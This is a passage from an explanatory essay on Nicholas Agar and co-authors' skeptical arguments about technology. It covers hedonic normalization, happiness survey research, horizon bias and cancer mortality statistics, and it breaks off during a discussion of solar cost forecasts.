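# "How to Think about Progress": Nicholas Agar's Skeptical Case about Technology

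## The book, its authors and the earlier work it extends

*How to Think about Progress: A Skeptic's Guide to Technology* (2024) is a short book about how much people should expect from new technology. Its authors are Nicholas Agar and Dan Weijers, ethicists at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, and Stuart Whatley, an American editor. They accept that technology has done a great deal of good and will do more. Their two main claims are that new technology raises happiness by less than people expect, and that technological solutions to large problems look closer than they are.

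Springer published the 135-page book in September 2024 in an academic series, the Library of Ethics and Applied Philosophy, but Whatley has said that Agar wanted help with a book that students and general readers could follow. The publisher's listing gives seven chapters after a preface and introduction. The authors begin with the people who make predictions and the error they think those people make, then take up disease and Mars as cases. The next chapter covers the idea that progress is exponential, and the last two are titled "The Hand-off" and "Waiting for the Techno Rapture". Happiness appears in none of the chapter titles, although the publisher's description includes unhappiness and loneliness among the problems that the authors discuss.

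Most of what is known about how the three worked together comes from *A skeptic's take on tech*, Kelly Greene's interview with Whatley for Wake Forest University's alumni magazine. Agar supplied "his core philosophical points". Whatley did much of the history and economics, and rewrote Agar's drafts to read more like journalism. In his day job, he similarly rewrites academics' work for a general audience at Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion essays to newspapers around the world. The three collaborated over video calls between North Carolina and New Zealand, and Whatley had still not met either co-author in person when Greene interviewed him.

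Whatley had known Agar's work for about nine years by then. As an opinion editor at HuffPost, he had used one of Agar's arguments in a piece on the "myth of busyness", and the two wrote several essays together during the COVID-19 pandemic. Whatley was interested in work and leisure. He makes what he calls an Aristotelian complaint, that technology is only ever a means and that people keep improving their means without asking what they want them for. Agar came to the subject through the ethics of human enhancement. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013), he gave reasons to doubt the case for radically extending human capacities. Since his diabetes diagnosis in the early 1990s, he has also seen the devices for managing the disease improve while a cure has not come.

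Weijers joined last, and Whatley did not tell Greene which parts Weijers wrote. Weijers studies well-being, edits the *International Journal of Wellbeing*, and has advised the New Zealand Treasury and the city government of Dubai on well-being policy. He probably contributed to the claim about happiness, which depends on that expertise, but this is an inference from his research, and the authors have not said so explicitly.

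### *The Sceptical Optimist*

Agar first made the claim about happiness at length before the collaboration, in *The Sceptical Optimist* (Oxford University Press, 2015), subtitled *Why Technology Isn't the Answer to Everything*. The book is about subjective well-being, or how good people's lives feel to them, which researchers usually measure by asking about mood or satisfaction with life. This is narrower than welfare in general. A woman may be healthier and richer than her grandmother was, and likely to live twenty years longer, yet report the same satisfaction with her life. Much of the disagreement about Agar's argument is about whether to keep to that measure.

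In 2015 Agar criticized what he calls radical optimism, the view that accelerating technology will soon end poverty and disease and make people much happier. In a HuffPost essay that year, he named several writers he associated with this view, including the science writer Matt Ridley, the physicist David Deutsch, the nanotechnology theorist K. Eric Drexler and Peter Diamandis, who founded the X Prize competitions for breakthrough inventions. A second essay, *Why a technologically enhanced future will not be as good as we think* (2015), written for his publisher's blog, describes some of their forecasts. Diamandis wants a world in which nine billion people have clean water, good food, first-rate medicine and energy that does not pollute. Drexler expects miniature robots to produce "a radical abundance beyond the dreams of any king". Agar grants that these writers acknowledge dangers, but says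 they trust later technology to fix the problems caused by earlier technology. On this view, climate change is a big problem, but a new technology will soon remove the carbon dioxide.

Agar spends a chapter on whether technology improves according to a law. The best-known candidate is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles roughly every two years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has built a general theory of exponential progress on such trends. Agar treats exponential improvement as a conditional law, one that holds only while certain conditions are met. But his main argument would hold even if Kurzweil were right about the pace, because it concerns what the improvements do for the people who live with them.

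That argument starts from a puzzle that Agar describes in a summary on his website. People suppose that future technologies would make them far happier. If that were right, the enormous technological gains since past centuries should have made people today far happier than their ancestors, but subjective well-being seems to have improved only modestly. He explains this by hedonic normalization, in which people come to treat the conditions and technologies they grow up with as normal and judge changes against them. Someone from today who woke up on a starship would be thrilled, but the crew, having grown up with starships, would find it normal.

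Agar states his conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. When a reader of the publisher's blog asked why anyone would improve conditions they were used to, he replied that technological progress does make things better ("clearly it does") and that his point was only that people overstate how much. Yet in an interview with the journalist N S Ramnath, which shares the book's main title, he said that a new therapy for a common disease would have a massive effect on a population's happiness at first, but that the long-run effect would be "close to zero". These are quite different claims, and they would justify different amounts of spending on research. The blog version is more cautious and easier to defend.

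Agar argues that being even a little too hopeful about technology matters, because people who overrate what it will do for their happiness will judge its risks to be worth taking. He thinks some of those risks are as grave as climate change or nuclear war. The benefits and harms are also shared unfairly between generations, because the people who first get a new technology enjoy most of the increase in happiness, while their descendants enjoy less of it and have to deal with the damage. In the book, he writes that the radical optimists give technological progress "an undeserved pre-eminence among all the goals pursued by our civilization".

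Agar does not oppose technology. He told Ramnath that he wanted to avoid both simple enthusiasm and undue pessimism, and that looking for technological solutions is part of the human condition "and it works". He recommends the attitude of an informed customer, who asks what a product costs and who profits from it before buying. He also described part of a philosopher's job as persuading people that their suspicion of change is often mistaken. He began his research thinking of poverty as a technological problem, to be solved by working out what poor people lack and inventing a way to deliver it. He came to think this view was too narrow, and devoted a chapter of the book to why technological progress will not end poverty.

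His practical proposal in 2015 was for societies to run what he calls progress experiments, with nuclear power and genetically modified crops as his examples. Societies would cooperate in trying out such technologies and learn from the results, instead of all rushing ahead at once. A final chapter covers the tempo of progress, or how fast a society should want its technology to advance.

### What the later book adds

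In 2015 Agar mostly asked how much happier technology makes people, and in 2024 he and his co-authors also asked how soon the promised technology will arrive. They describe a mistake they call horizon bias, the tendency to believe that whatever we can envisage achieving with technology is close at hand. The term had already appeared in the title of Agar's May 2020 Project Syndicate essay, "The Horizon Bias in Human Innovation".

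In a statement of their aims printed with a published excerpt, Agar, Whatley and Weijers say they want readers to reject overly optimistic views of how quickly technology can advance. Separately, they want readers to temper their expectations of what breakthroughs will do for well-being "even if they do happen".

A cure for cancer shows why the separation is needed, because Agar uses it in both phases of his work to make different points. In 2015 it was one of his examples of an advance whose effect on happiness people overstate. In the 2024 excerpt he uses it as an example of an advance that people expected too soon. Researchers in the early 1970s were confident in the new chemotherapies and expected to defeat cancer within five years, but half a century later they still haven't.

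Suppose first that a cure for cancer arrives in 2030, about when the optimists predicted. Patients and their families are overjoyed, and surveys may well reflect that for some years. But a child born in 2060 thinks of cancer roughly as people now think of smallpox, as something in history books, and it does not occur to her that its absence is a reason to be satisfied with her life. If most people are like her, average subjective well-being in 2100 could be about what it would have been without the cure. Agar's claim about happiness would then be true, but the warning about timing would have been misplaced in this case.

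Now suppose that the cure takes until 2150, much later than anyone alive today expected, but that the gain in happiness lasts. Perhaps people never fully adjust to severe pain or the early death of a parent, so a world with less of them stays happier. The authors would then be right about timing but wrong about happiness. In both stories the cure is clearly worth having, because it saves lives whatever the surveys show.

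The two claims also call for different evidence. Testing the claim about timing means comparing old forecasts with what happened. Testing the one about happiness requires data on how people feel over long periods, preferably across generations, which is much harder to get. The claims have different implications for policy too. If a cure is further off than it looks, that is a reason to put more effort into things that already help, and Whatley told Greene that the decline of smoking has done more against cancer than anything from the laboratories. The claim about happiness gives no such reason. A generation that grows up among non-smokers will presumably find that normal, so if normalization erodes the gains from a new drug, it should also erode the gains from a public health campaign. The authors' preference for social and political measures over technological ones is therefore supported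 mainly by the argument about timing.

The advice has changed along with the question. In 2015 Agar proposed experiments with new technologies. The 2024 authors distinguish grand progress, which depends on a future breakthrough, from normal progress, which people can make with existing technologies, and they ask readers to plan as if only normal progress were available. They also have a more political aim. Whatley argued to Greene that forecasts by rich and confident people steer investment, so predicting a future can turn into shaping it, and he would like more people than "a few billionaires" to have a say. In their statement of aims, the authors make the same point about Elon Musk, whose wealth lets him make forecasts without fear of being wrong. They encourage students to make their own forecasts.

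### Reception

Searches turned up no independent review of the 2024 book. The coverage comes largely from the authors or from institutions connected with them. The *Stanford Social Innovation Review* ran the excerpt. Greene's interview appeared in the magazine of the university where Whatley took his degree, and Whatley's employer, Project Syndicate, published *Nicholas Agar Says More*, an interview about the book's treatment of Musk and Mars. In November 2024 Project Syndicate also published Agar and Whatley's (2024) *The Techno-Realist Manifesto*, a brief version of the argument about timing. Its title is a response to the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Outlets that take Project Syndicate's essays republished it, including *The Jakarta Post* and New Zealand's interest.co.nz. The authors later used the book's ideas in a piece for the opinion site UnHerd about claims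 for AI in the American government. This coverage shows that editors found the argument worth printing, but it is little evidence that the argument is sound.

Talea Anderson (2015) reviewed *The Sceptical Optimist* for *Library Journal*, which American librarians use in choosing what to buy, and recommended it to readers of philosophy, sociology and ethics. Agar faults the radical optimists for leaving human nature out of their forecasts, but his own proposal that societies cooperate in developing safe technologies struck her as rather utopian. Her criticism is fair, though it applies to his remedy rather than his claim about happiness.

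The philosopher John Danaher gives the most searching response in *Techno-Optimism*, a paper for the journal *Philosophy and Technology*. He calls Agar's argument a version of the "treadmill critique", which holds that as life improves, people raise the standard by which they judge it and so never come to find it good. Danaher gives the critique some credit, since psychologists have documented that individuals adapt to changes in their circumstances, but he denies that it defeats techno-optimism. One reason is that the critique may not always hold. Some optimists, most prominently David Pearce, expect technology to raise the level of happiness to which people return, though accepting this reply takes a good deal of faith in a technology nobody has yet built. Danaher's stronger reason is that longer lives, less absolute poverty and fewer deadly illnesses are good whether or not people get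 used to them. He notes that Agar concedes that subjective well-being and satisfaction may be the only values the treadmill affects. Danaher also concludes that the strong forms of techno-optimism are indefensible. But if he is right about the treadmill, an optimist who cares chiefly about how long and how healthily people live can accept everything Agar says about happiness and remain an optimist.

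## Hedonic normalization: why new technology may add less happiness than expected

Agar's claim about happiness depends on hedonic normalization, in which people judge changes against what they grew up with. It is easy to confuse with hedonic adaptation, the tendency of a person's happiness to return towards its earlier level after a change for better or worse. *Take in Your Hen* (Gregory 2026), a philosophical defence of adaptation, gives the example of Sarah, who is overjoyed when she gets a permanent academic post and after a while takes it for granted. Sarah adapts to a change she has lived through. If she had a daughter a few years later, the daughter would show normalization instead, because she would have grown up with her mother's job security and would see it as normal.

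Psychologists can study adaptation by following the same people before and after an event. Normalization is harder to study because it is a difference between people who grew up in different conditions, and researchers can't observe the same person growing up in both. Danaher says the psychology of adaptation gives Agar's argument some support, but the research he has in mind is about changes within a single life. That research makes normalization more believable, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is.

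Agar's argument for hedonic normalization is evolutionary. In his 2015 essay for Oxford University Press, he contrasts humans with walruses and meerkats, which would probably not survive if they swapped habitats. A child raised in the high Himalayas finds them normal, and Agar thinks the same flexibility helps people adapt to the technology around them. He adds in his HuffPost essay that people in permanent awe of their surroundings would never get around to improving their lives. The argument is plausible, but a child who has always been hungry can find hunger normal and still suffer from it, so the argument doesn't show how much of a gain or loss normalization removes.

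### Imagined visits to other times

In the 2015 essays, Agar uses normalization to explain a mistake about other periods. The argument has four steps:

1. To judge how happy people were in the past, or will be in the future, we imagine being sent there ourselves.
2. We would arrive with the baseline of our own time, while the people who live there have the baseline of theirs.
3. Our imagined reaction is therefore a poor guide to their feelings. It makes the past seem more miserable than it was and the future more joyful than it will be.
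4. People who overrate what progress does for happiness will take risks for its sake that they should refuse.

Agar's past example is Pompeii, where the classicist Mary Beard describes streets covered in dung, rotting vegetables, human excrement and flies. A visitor from a modern city would be revolted. Agar has no doubt that the Pompeians would have preferred cleaner streets, but he thinks the filth did not lower their spirits the way it would lower the visitor's. His future example is Captain Picard of *Star Trek*, who makes tea by speaking to a machine. Agar says Picard gets about as much of a thrill from this as people today get from a kettle.

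The argument is most persuasive when Agar applies it to the present. A visitor from 2525 would be disgusted by today's food and horrified by today's diseases, yet few people now feel wretched because they lack the medicine of 2525. So it would be odd to insist that the Romans felt wretched because they lacked ours.

Survey research gives the first step some support. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, report the economist Richard Easterlin's finding that in every country and age group, with trivial exceptions, people rated their past happiness lower than their present happiness and their future happiness higher. Yet average present happiness stayed about the same. Easterlin's explanation was that people judge their past or future income by their present aspirations. This resembles the case of Agar's time traveller, but within a single lifetime.

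The step about risk is weaker, because normalization should work on bad conditions too. Gregory points out that adaptation presumably spares people in bad circumstances from continual misery. By the same reasoning, a girl born in 2100 into a world of hotter summers and fewer animals would find that world normal, and it would harm her happiness less than we might expect. If Agar discounts the benefits of progress for this reason, he also has to discount some of its harms. His argument is stronger for nuclear war and extinction, which are among the dangers he mentions, because the people killed cannot adapt.

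### Replacement

Normalization affects whole societies because each new generation resets what counts as normal technology. Agar calls this turnover of generations "replacement", and in the HuffPost essay he compares it to ageing. Every person ages one year per year, but the average age of a population rises far more slowly, if at all, because old people die and babies are born. He thinks happiness from technology is similar, because the people who first get an invention may be much happier for it, but people who have always had it then replace them.

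In his interview with Ramnath, Agar makes the same point by imagining an immortal who could barely light a fire ten thousand years ago and would be amazed by the modern world. Real people take the technology they grow up with as normal. Agar's own children don't find iPads exciting and ask whether the family hasn't always had them.

A forecast can overstate the happiness gained from new technology if it ignores the replacement of first users by later generations. As a hypothetical example, suppose five successive generations each invent one technology. Each technology raises its first users' happiness by 1 point on a 10-point scale, and every later generation keeps 0.2 of a point from it. A forecaster who adds up the first users' reactions will predict a gain of 5 points. The sixth generation inherits all five technologies and invents nothing, so its actual gain is only 1 point (5 × 0.2).

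The fifth generation gets 1 point from its own invention and 0.8 from the four it inherited, and its total of 1.8 is higher than the sixth generation's. So a society that keeps inventing gives every generation the pleasure of being the first to use something, even if later generations keep none of that pleasure. An optimist could accept replacement entirely and still argue for a steady supply of new technology, because happiness would fall if the supply stopped. But the optimist would have to assume that the first users' pleasure lasts through their own lives, and hedonic adaptation makes that doubtful.

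The example also shows how the two versions of Agar's conclusion differ. The cautious version, from his blog reply, is true as long as later generations keep less than the full point. The stronger version, which he gave Ramnath, requires them to keep almost nothing, rather than 0.2 of a point. Gregory cites an estimate that adaptation removes the long-term benefit of 60% of any gain in income. If inventions behaved like income, later generations would keep 0.4 of a point from each, for a lasting gain of 2 points instead of 5, which would fit the cautious version but not the stronger one.

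### Diabetes

The 2024 book applies the idea to Agar's own illness, diabetes. Whatley told Greene that the progress diabetes patients have seen is "both some and none", depending on how one frames it. A patient in 1990 would have loved the devices available in 2024 for monitoring blood sugar and giving insulin. Someone diagnosed today starts with those devices and hopes for a cure in thirty years. Whatley compares this to the step from an iPhone 10 to an iPhone 15, as nobody knew what they were missing when the 10 came out.

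This is a good account of how patients judge progress, but a weaker one of how happy they are. The comparison with phones is also a bit misleading. A better phone mostly adds features, which people don't miss if they have never had them, whereas a better insulin device prevents harm. A patient who avoids a dangerous drop in blood sugar is spared the episode even if she thinks of her device as ordinary.

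Whatley also told Greene that people who remember life before the internet and the iPhone don't necessarily remember being less happy. That may be true of him and his friends, but in the American polls from 1959 to 2008 that Prati and Senik collected, respondents rated their lives of five years earlier 0.74 points lower, on average, than their present lives on a scale from 0 to 10. The pollsters did not ask how much technology had to do with the difference.

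### What people may not get used to

Danaher's stronger reply to Agar is that longer and healthier lives are good even for people who are used to them. He allows that there may be an upper limit to a worthwhile lifespan and that each extra year may add less than the one before. But gaining less from each extra year is different from getting used to a longer life, and someone who lives to 150 is still better off, all things considered, than someone who dies at 70.

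Agar concedes that the treadmill may affect only subjective well-being and satisfaction, which considerably weakens the step about risk. Suppose a government is deciding whether to permit a risky line of medical research that could prevent a million early deaths. Hedonic normalization gives it a reason to ignore forecasts of a happier society in 2100, but no reason to ignore the people whose lives could be saved, and saving them was probably the main argument for the research.

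The other reply is that technology might raise the baseline itself. Danaher adds that a world where everyone had a higher baseline would contain more good, even if people adapted to their new level. If such a technology is possible, the hedonic treadmill need not be permanent, but this reply doesn't show that the cars and phones people already have make them lastingly happier.

It is also unclear whether people get used to the worst things. In the HuffPost essay, Agar discusses Matt Ridley's description of life in 1800, with its bronchitic coughs, smallpox, untreated toothache and food that people today would find inedible. Agar groups these together, but they seem different. Taste in food depends heavily on what a person grew up eating, whereas a toothache comes from a nerve and would presumably hurt someone who had never heard of dentists. Agar comes close to saying this when he tells Ramnath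 that people want the world to stay as it is unless they are suffering, in which case they want change.

Research on adaptation gives some support to the distinction. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, reports Easterlin's view that people tend to adapt less to changes in family life and health, so improvements there are more likely to last. Prati and Senik reject the popular belief that victims of severe accidents quickly recover all their happiness. In the 1978 study usually cited for this belief, the accident victims rated themselves significantly less happy than a comparison group did.

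The death of a child is the hardest case for Agar. Parents in 1800 knew that a child might well die, and most would have seen it happen in other families or their own. This may have softened their grief. But people can know that a loss is common and still mind it, and the studies of accident victims can't settle the matter, because those people grew up healthy and then lost something. If such grief hardly normalizes, the fall in child deaths has made an enormous and lasting difference to how people feel, and the strong version of Agar's claim is wrong about one of the largest achievements of medicine and sanitation.

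### Income, innovation and happiness over the long run

Agar infers normalization from the modest growth of happiness since earlier centuries, but surveys of happiness go back only to the mid-twentieth century. Most research on these surveys concerns income, an imperfect stand-in for technology. Its central finding, the Easterlin Paradox, is that people in richer countries are happier on average at any one time, but countries whose economies grow faster over the long run do not become happier any faster.

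O'Connor, who has worked on the paradox with Easterlin, explains that researchers test it by estimating each country's long-run trends in income per person and life satisfaction, then checking whether life satisfaction rises faster in countries where income grows faster. The trends cover at least ten years so that booms and recessions don't dominate. Easterlin and O'Connor did this in 2022 with two datasets covering up to 123 countries. On their largest estimate, a country would need an extra percentage point of annual growth for about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. By then its people would be about 2.7 times as rich as they would otherwise have been.

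Poor countries show much the same pattern, though one might expect money to matter most there. Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, but its average life satisfaction fell. India's economy grew impressively while its happiness stagnated. Brazil's income more than doubled, with only a modest gain in happiness. Results differ when countries are grouped in other ways. Sabev (2026), in *From Economic Growth to Sustainable Wellbeing*, sorted 134 countries into six regions and found that growth went with higher well-being in emerging Asia and Latin America and with lower well-being in the Global North. Easterlin and O'Connor also set apart 13 formerly communist countries, because the surveys there began after the collapse and so measured a recovery. That seems reasonable, but O'Connor notes that not every researcher does it.

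The evidence on innovation itself is thinner. Castellacci (2025), in *The Effects of Innovation on Well-being*, reports that American patents per person rose by 330% between 1980 and 2020. Average happiness rose by 4% between 1980 and 2008, and life satisfaction fell by 4% between 2005 and 2020. The periods don't match, and patent counts are a crude measure of how much technology has changed people's lives.

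Castellacci also built a computer simulation of a population that starts with 1,000 people, who work, study, adopt new technologies and compare their incomes with those of their peers. Well-being in the simulation grows much more slowly than income, and it falls for the poorest fifth. Castellacci built adaptation and comparison into the equations, at strengths taken from earlier research, so the result shows what they would lead to but is not separate evidence that they occur. The simulated people adapt only to their own income in the previous period and do not inherit a sense of what is normal, so the model includes hedonic adaptation but not hedonic normalization.

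Other things could produce the same flat line. If people care how they compare with their neighbours, raising everyone's income doesn't change the comparison. Growth may also bring pollution, congestion or a loss of trust that cancels its benefits. In that case, people would have gained from the new technology but lost elsewhere, and the remedy would be to reduce those losses.

O'Connor's review includes evidence against a sweeping version of normalization, because it shows that happiness can change durably. Most of the countries in the 2022 study became happier over long periods, though not because their economies grew faster, and Easterlin concluded that full employment and a social safety net raise happiness. People can grow up with unemployment insurance just as they grow up with cars. If unemployment insurance keeps its effect on happiness over decades and cars do not, familiarity alone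 can't explain the difference, and what each does for people also matters.

### Whether the scale itself moves

All of this assumes that a 7 on a survey means the same thing from one decade to the next, which Prati and Senik question. The surveys they use ask people to imagine a ladder, with the worst possible life at 0 and "the best possible life for you" at 10. If the best possible life improves, a person needs a better life than before to choose the same rung. Flat scores might then mean that people have become more satisfied but also rate their lives more strictly.

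They write the two possibilities as formulas, where *c* is a person's circumstances, *a* is the standard that rises with them, *h* is the satisfaction the person feels, and *f* is how the person turns that feeling into a number. On the treadmill view, the reported score is *f*(*h*(*c*, *a*)), so the rising standard changes the feeling itself. On the rescaling view, it is *f*(*h*(*c*), *a*), so the standard changes only the number. Reported scores look the same in both cases.

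To see what rescaling would imply, Prati and Senik used American polls that asked people to rate both their present lives and their lives five years earlier. In 1959 the average score was 6.58. In 1964 it was 6.81, but people then rated their lives of five years earlier at only 5.92. Prati and Senik attributed 0.12 points of the gap between 6.58 and 5.92 to faulty memory, an estimate they made by questioning more than 1,600 Americans twice, two weeks apart. If the rest is rescaling and the bottom of the scale kept its meaning, each point in 1964 stood for about 9% more satisfaction than in 1959, and 6.81 was equivalent to about 7.4 on the old scale. Repeating the calculation up to 2008 puts American satisfaction at about 2.5 times its 1959 level. If the whole scale shifted upwards instead of stretching, satisfaction roughly doubled. Income per person almost tripled over the same years.

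These numbers depend on people remembering how they felt. Easterlin thought people instead recall their old circumstances and judge them by today's standards. That would also produce the low scores for the past, and Agar attributes the same mistake to anyone who imagines life in Pompeii. So if Agar is right about how people judge other times, he can answer Prati and Senik, who accept that the data fit both views and do not try to determine how much of each is true.

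The war in Ukraine makes it hard to dismiss rescaling altogether. Average reported life satisfaction there was the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion in between. It is hard to believe that Ukrainians felt as satisfied as before, and more likely that many had lowered their idea of the best life available to them. If scores can stay steady through a loss of that size, they can also stay steady through a large gain, so steady scores are not enough to support the strong claim that technology's long-run effect on happiness is close to zero. The weaker claim, that people expect too much happiness from new technology, is more secure because it requires only that some of the first users' delight fades.

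## Horizon bias: why technological solutions look closer than they are

The claim about timing depends on horizon bias, which Agar and his co-authors have described differently over the years. Agar (2020), in his first essay on the subject, described it as the belief that "what could happen will inevitably happen soon". In the 2024 book, it is the belief that anything "we can envisage accomplishing with technology" is within reach. Agar and Whatley changed "we" to "experts" in *The Techno-Realist Manifesto*. Whatley and Agar (2025), in an UnHerd piece the following March, called it a cultural propensity to "systematically overestimate the proximity of technologically driven outcomes".

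Hardly anyone believes that everything imaginable is close. Most people can picture a hotel on Mars without expecting one in their lifetime. The 2025 wording is easier to defend and test because it requires only that people's estimates of when a technology will arrive are too early more often than too late.

Horizon bias overlaps with two older ideas, the planning fallacy and Amara's law. The planning fallacy, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s, is people's habit of underestimating how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks ran late. A homeowner who expects a new kitchen in six weeks may be committing it, but builders already know how to fit a kitchen, whereas horizon bias mostly concerns goals that nobody yet knows how to reach. Horizon bias also affects spectators as well as planners. Amara's law, named after the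 futurist Roy Amara, holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Horizon bias is consistent with the first half of the law but has no counterpart to the second.

### Why distant solutions look near

Agar and colleagues attribute horizon bias partly to selective memory. They say people remember the eradication of smallpox and the moon landing but forget what earlier enthusiasts promised and failed to deliver. In the early years of the internet, politicians as different as Al Gore and Newt Gingrich expected it to bring a new age of freedom, as earlier generations had expected of new means of communication and transport. Agar and colleagues compare the public to gamblers. Casinos have found that a mystery prize keeps people playing better than a prize they can see, because it might be a Porsche. A gambler who wins a steak dinner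 instead forgets about the Porsche and goes back for the next draw.

Memory can also fail in the other direction, since people forget the experts who said that something couldn't be done. And some failed promises are well remembered. "How to Think about Progress" quotes the investor Peter Thiel's complaint that we wanted flying cars and got Twitter, which only works because people remember the promise of flying cars.

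Detailed stories also make a goal seem nearer. In his interview with Project Syndicate, Agar describes how someone presents an enticing vision, such as colonies on Mars, and then lays out the steps to reach it. None of the steps is impossible and each comes with scientific detail, so the listener believes the whole story. Whatley and Agar add that even the futurist Jane McGonigal, who encourages people to imagine the future vividly, accepts research showing that vivid detail makes an event seem more likely.

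If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of working, the whole plan has only about a 35% chance. But optimism can be more reasonable when a goal has several routes. With three independent routes, each with a 35% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 73%. The book's argument is therefore stronger against a particular plan for Mars than against the general hope of clean energy, which engineers can pursue in many ways at once.

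The last part of the explanation is ignorance. Agar and Whatley say that our sense of what is possible "expands with ignorance", so people who know little biology find it easy to believe in a cure for ageing. They also say that the bias matters most in experts, even though experts know more, because experts understand the early steps but have to guess at the later ones, and other people believe them.

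Agar's 2020 essay gives an example from the 1990s, when the medical researcher Judah Folkman found that certain drugs could cut off the blood supply to tumours. James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, predicted that Folkman would cure cancer in two years. Folkman claimed only that he could take good care of a mouse with cancer. Two years later, Watson admitted he had been wrong and extended his prediction by another two years. The best-known drug to come out of the discovery, Avastin, modestly extends some patients' lives.

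Agar contrasts Elon Musk's plan for Mars with the moon landing, which he says its planners worked out "to the last boring detail". Whatley and Agar reported in 2025 that Musk's target date had slipped from 2022 to 2024, then 2026, then 2028. But the contrast is clearer in hindsight. A skeptic in 1961 could fairly have called the moonshot a vision with steps missing. When President Kennedy committed the United States that May to landing on the moon by the end of the decade, NASA had not yet decided whether to fly there directly or send down a separate landing craft.

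### The war on cancer

Whatley told Greene that cancer is the authors' most powerful example. President Nixon declared war on it in 1971, and researchers who hoped to win within five years were badly wrong. In the American Cancer Society's annual report, *Cancer statistics, 2026*, Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues expect about 626,000 Americans to die of cancer in 2026.

*How to Think about Progress* says that the chemotherapies of that era have made "hardly a dent on the overall cancer mortality statistics". Whatley told Greene that incidence rates are similar to those of fifty years ago, and that the decline in smoking has done more than laboratory research. Agar was more generous in 2020, when he wrote that the scientists of 1971 would see "vast improvements" in today's figures.

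Incidence, the rate of new diagnoses, is a poor measure of treatment because treatment mostly helps people who have already been diagnosed. Incidence also rises when doctors look harder for cancer. The rate among American men jumped in the early 1990s because a blood test was finding prostate cancers that had caused no symptoms. Whatley is still roughly right about incidence. Siegel and colleagues report that the rate has been stable for men since 2014 and has risen slowly for women since 1978.

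The age-adjusted death rate is a better guide. About 5,000 more Americans died of cancer in 2023 than in 2022, but the population had grown and aged, and the adjusted rate fell by 1.5%. That rate rose by 0.5% a year from 1975 to 1991 and then fell by 34% by 2023, leaving it a little more than a quarter below its 1975 level. Siegel and colleagues estimate that 4.8 million more people would have died if the rate had stayed at its peak. This is a large improvement, but treatment accounts for only part of it.

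Goddard, Feuer and colleagues (2024) used statistical models to divide the credit for five common cancers between 1975 and 2020. The National Cancer Institute's summary, *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors* (2024), gives these figures:

| Cancer | Deaths expected without any intervention | Deaths averted | Treatment's share of deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
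| Lung | 9.2 million | 3.45 million | 2% |
| Breast | 2.71 million | 1 million | 75% |
| Colorectal | 3.45 million | 940,000 | 21% |
| Prostate | 1.01 million | 360,000 | 44% |
| Cervical | 370,000 | 160,000 | 0% |

Tobacco control accounts for nearly all the lung cancer deaths averted, about 3.4 million. Screening and treatment together averted about 2.6 million deaths across the five cancers. So Whatley is right about smoking here, even if we count screening tests as laboratory products, which seems fair.

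Treatment alone prevented about 1.2 million deaths, or 7% of the 16.7 million otherwise expected in the models. "Hardly a dent" is a harsh description of that but not an absurd one, especially as chemotherapy is only one kind of treatment. The phrase fits breast cancer poorly, because treatment prevented more than a quarter of the expected deaths from that disease.

These five cancers cause less than half of all cancer deaths, and they don't include some of the cancers for which drugs have helped most. Five-year survival for chronic myeloid leukemia rose from 22% in the mid-1970s to 70%, thanks to drugs that allow most patients a nearly normal lifespan. Earlier diagnosis can raise survival rates even if patients don't live any longer. But Siegel and colleagues also find that death rates for leukemia and melanoma have fallen while incidence rose, and they credit treatment. Lung cancer treatment,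 which Goddard and colleagues describe as largely palliative before 2014, has improved too. Men's death rate from lung cancer has recently fallen by 4.7% a year, compared with 3% for new cases.

Agar's wording in 2020 therefore fits the evidence better than the book's. The claim about timing survives, since it needs only the failed forecast.

The 2020 essay also explains why cancer is so hard to eliminate. A drug that kills 99% of cancer cells leaves the resistant ones, which multiply until the tumour has grown back, whereas an army that kills 99% of the enemy's soldiers has won. A near-cure can look like the last step before a cure, yet no cure may follow for decades. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts about cancer, but it doesn't apply to solar panels, because the obstacles to improving them don't evolve resistance.

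### Planning without the breakthrough

"How to Think about Progress" is most concerned with what it calls civilizational problems, which affect everyone and threaten a way of life without implying human extinction. Climate change and pandemics are the clearest cases. The book also includes cancer and the colonization of Mars, though Mars is an odd choice because the lack of a colony there doesn't threaten anyone's way of life.

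Agar and Whatley argue that trust in future fixes creates moral hazard, the economists' term for insurance making people less careful. If a machine will one day remove carbon dioxide from the air cheaply, there seems less reason to stop emitting it now. They note that major corporations have set carbon-neutrality targets based on very hopeful forecasts for carbon removal. Whatley told Greene he worries that politicians who believe in such fixes won't invest in duller measures that work, like installing solar panels.

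The book adds that hopes for technology crowd out social and political remedies, because engineered solutions make "fewer awkward requests of us". Lab-grown, low-carbon steaks are more pleasant to think about than eating less meat. The authors argue by example and don't measure how much less people do when they expect a technological fix. The effect could be small, since a voter who opposes a carbon tax may simply dislike taxes and have no view about carbon removal.

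*How to Think about Progress* advises counting only on normal progress, not on the breakthroughs that grand progress needs. That advice would have worked well for cancer. A planner in 1971 who expected no new drugs would have concentrated on reducing smoking, and the decline in smoking saved more lives than treatment did, at least in the five cancers that Goddard and colleagues studied.

More surprisingly, *How to Think about Progress* defends the metaphor of war. Susan Sontag objected to the war on cancer and hoped for better metaphors. The book replies that war brings to mind organized effort by a whole population, and that people remember the Second World War more for soldiers who risked everything for each other than for Spitfires and Sherman tanks. If the metaphor can rouse people to act together against a pandemic, the book favors using it until something better comes along. But people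 also expect to win wars, and that expectation was the problem in 1971. Agar's own comparison of soldiers with cancer cells is a good argument for finding another metaphor.

### Solar power, vaccines and the lottery ticket

Past forecasts of the cost of solar power were much too high, whereas they should have been too low if people generally think technological solutions are closer than they are. Way et al. (2022), in *Joule*, looked at 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, costs fell by about 80%, compared with about 23% at the average projected rate.

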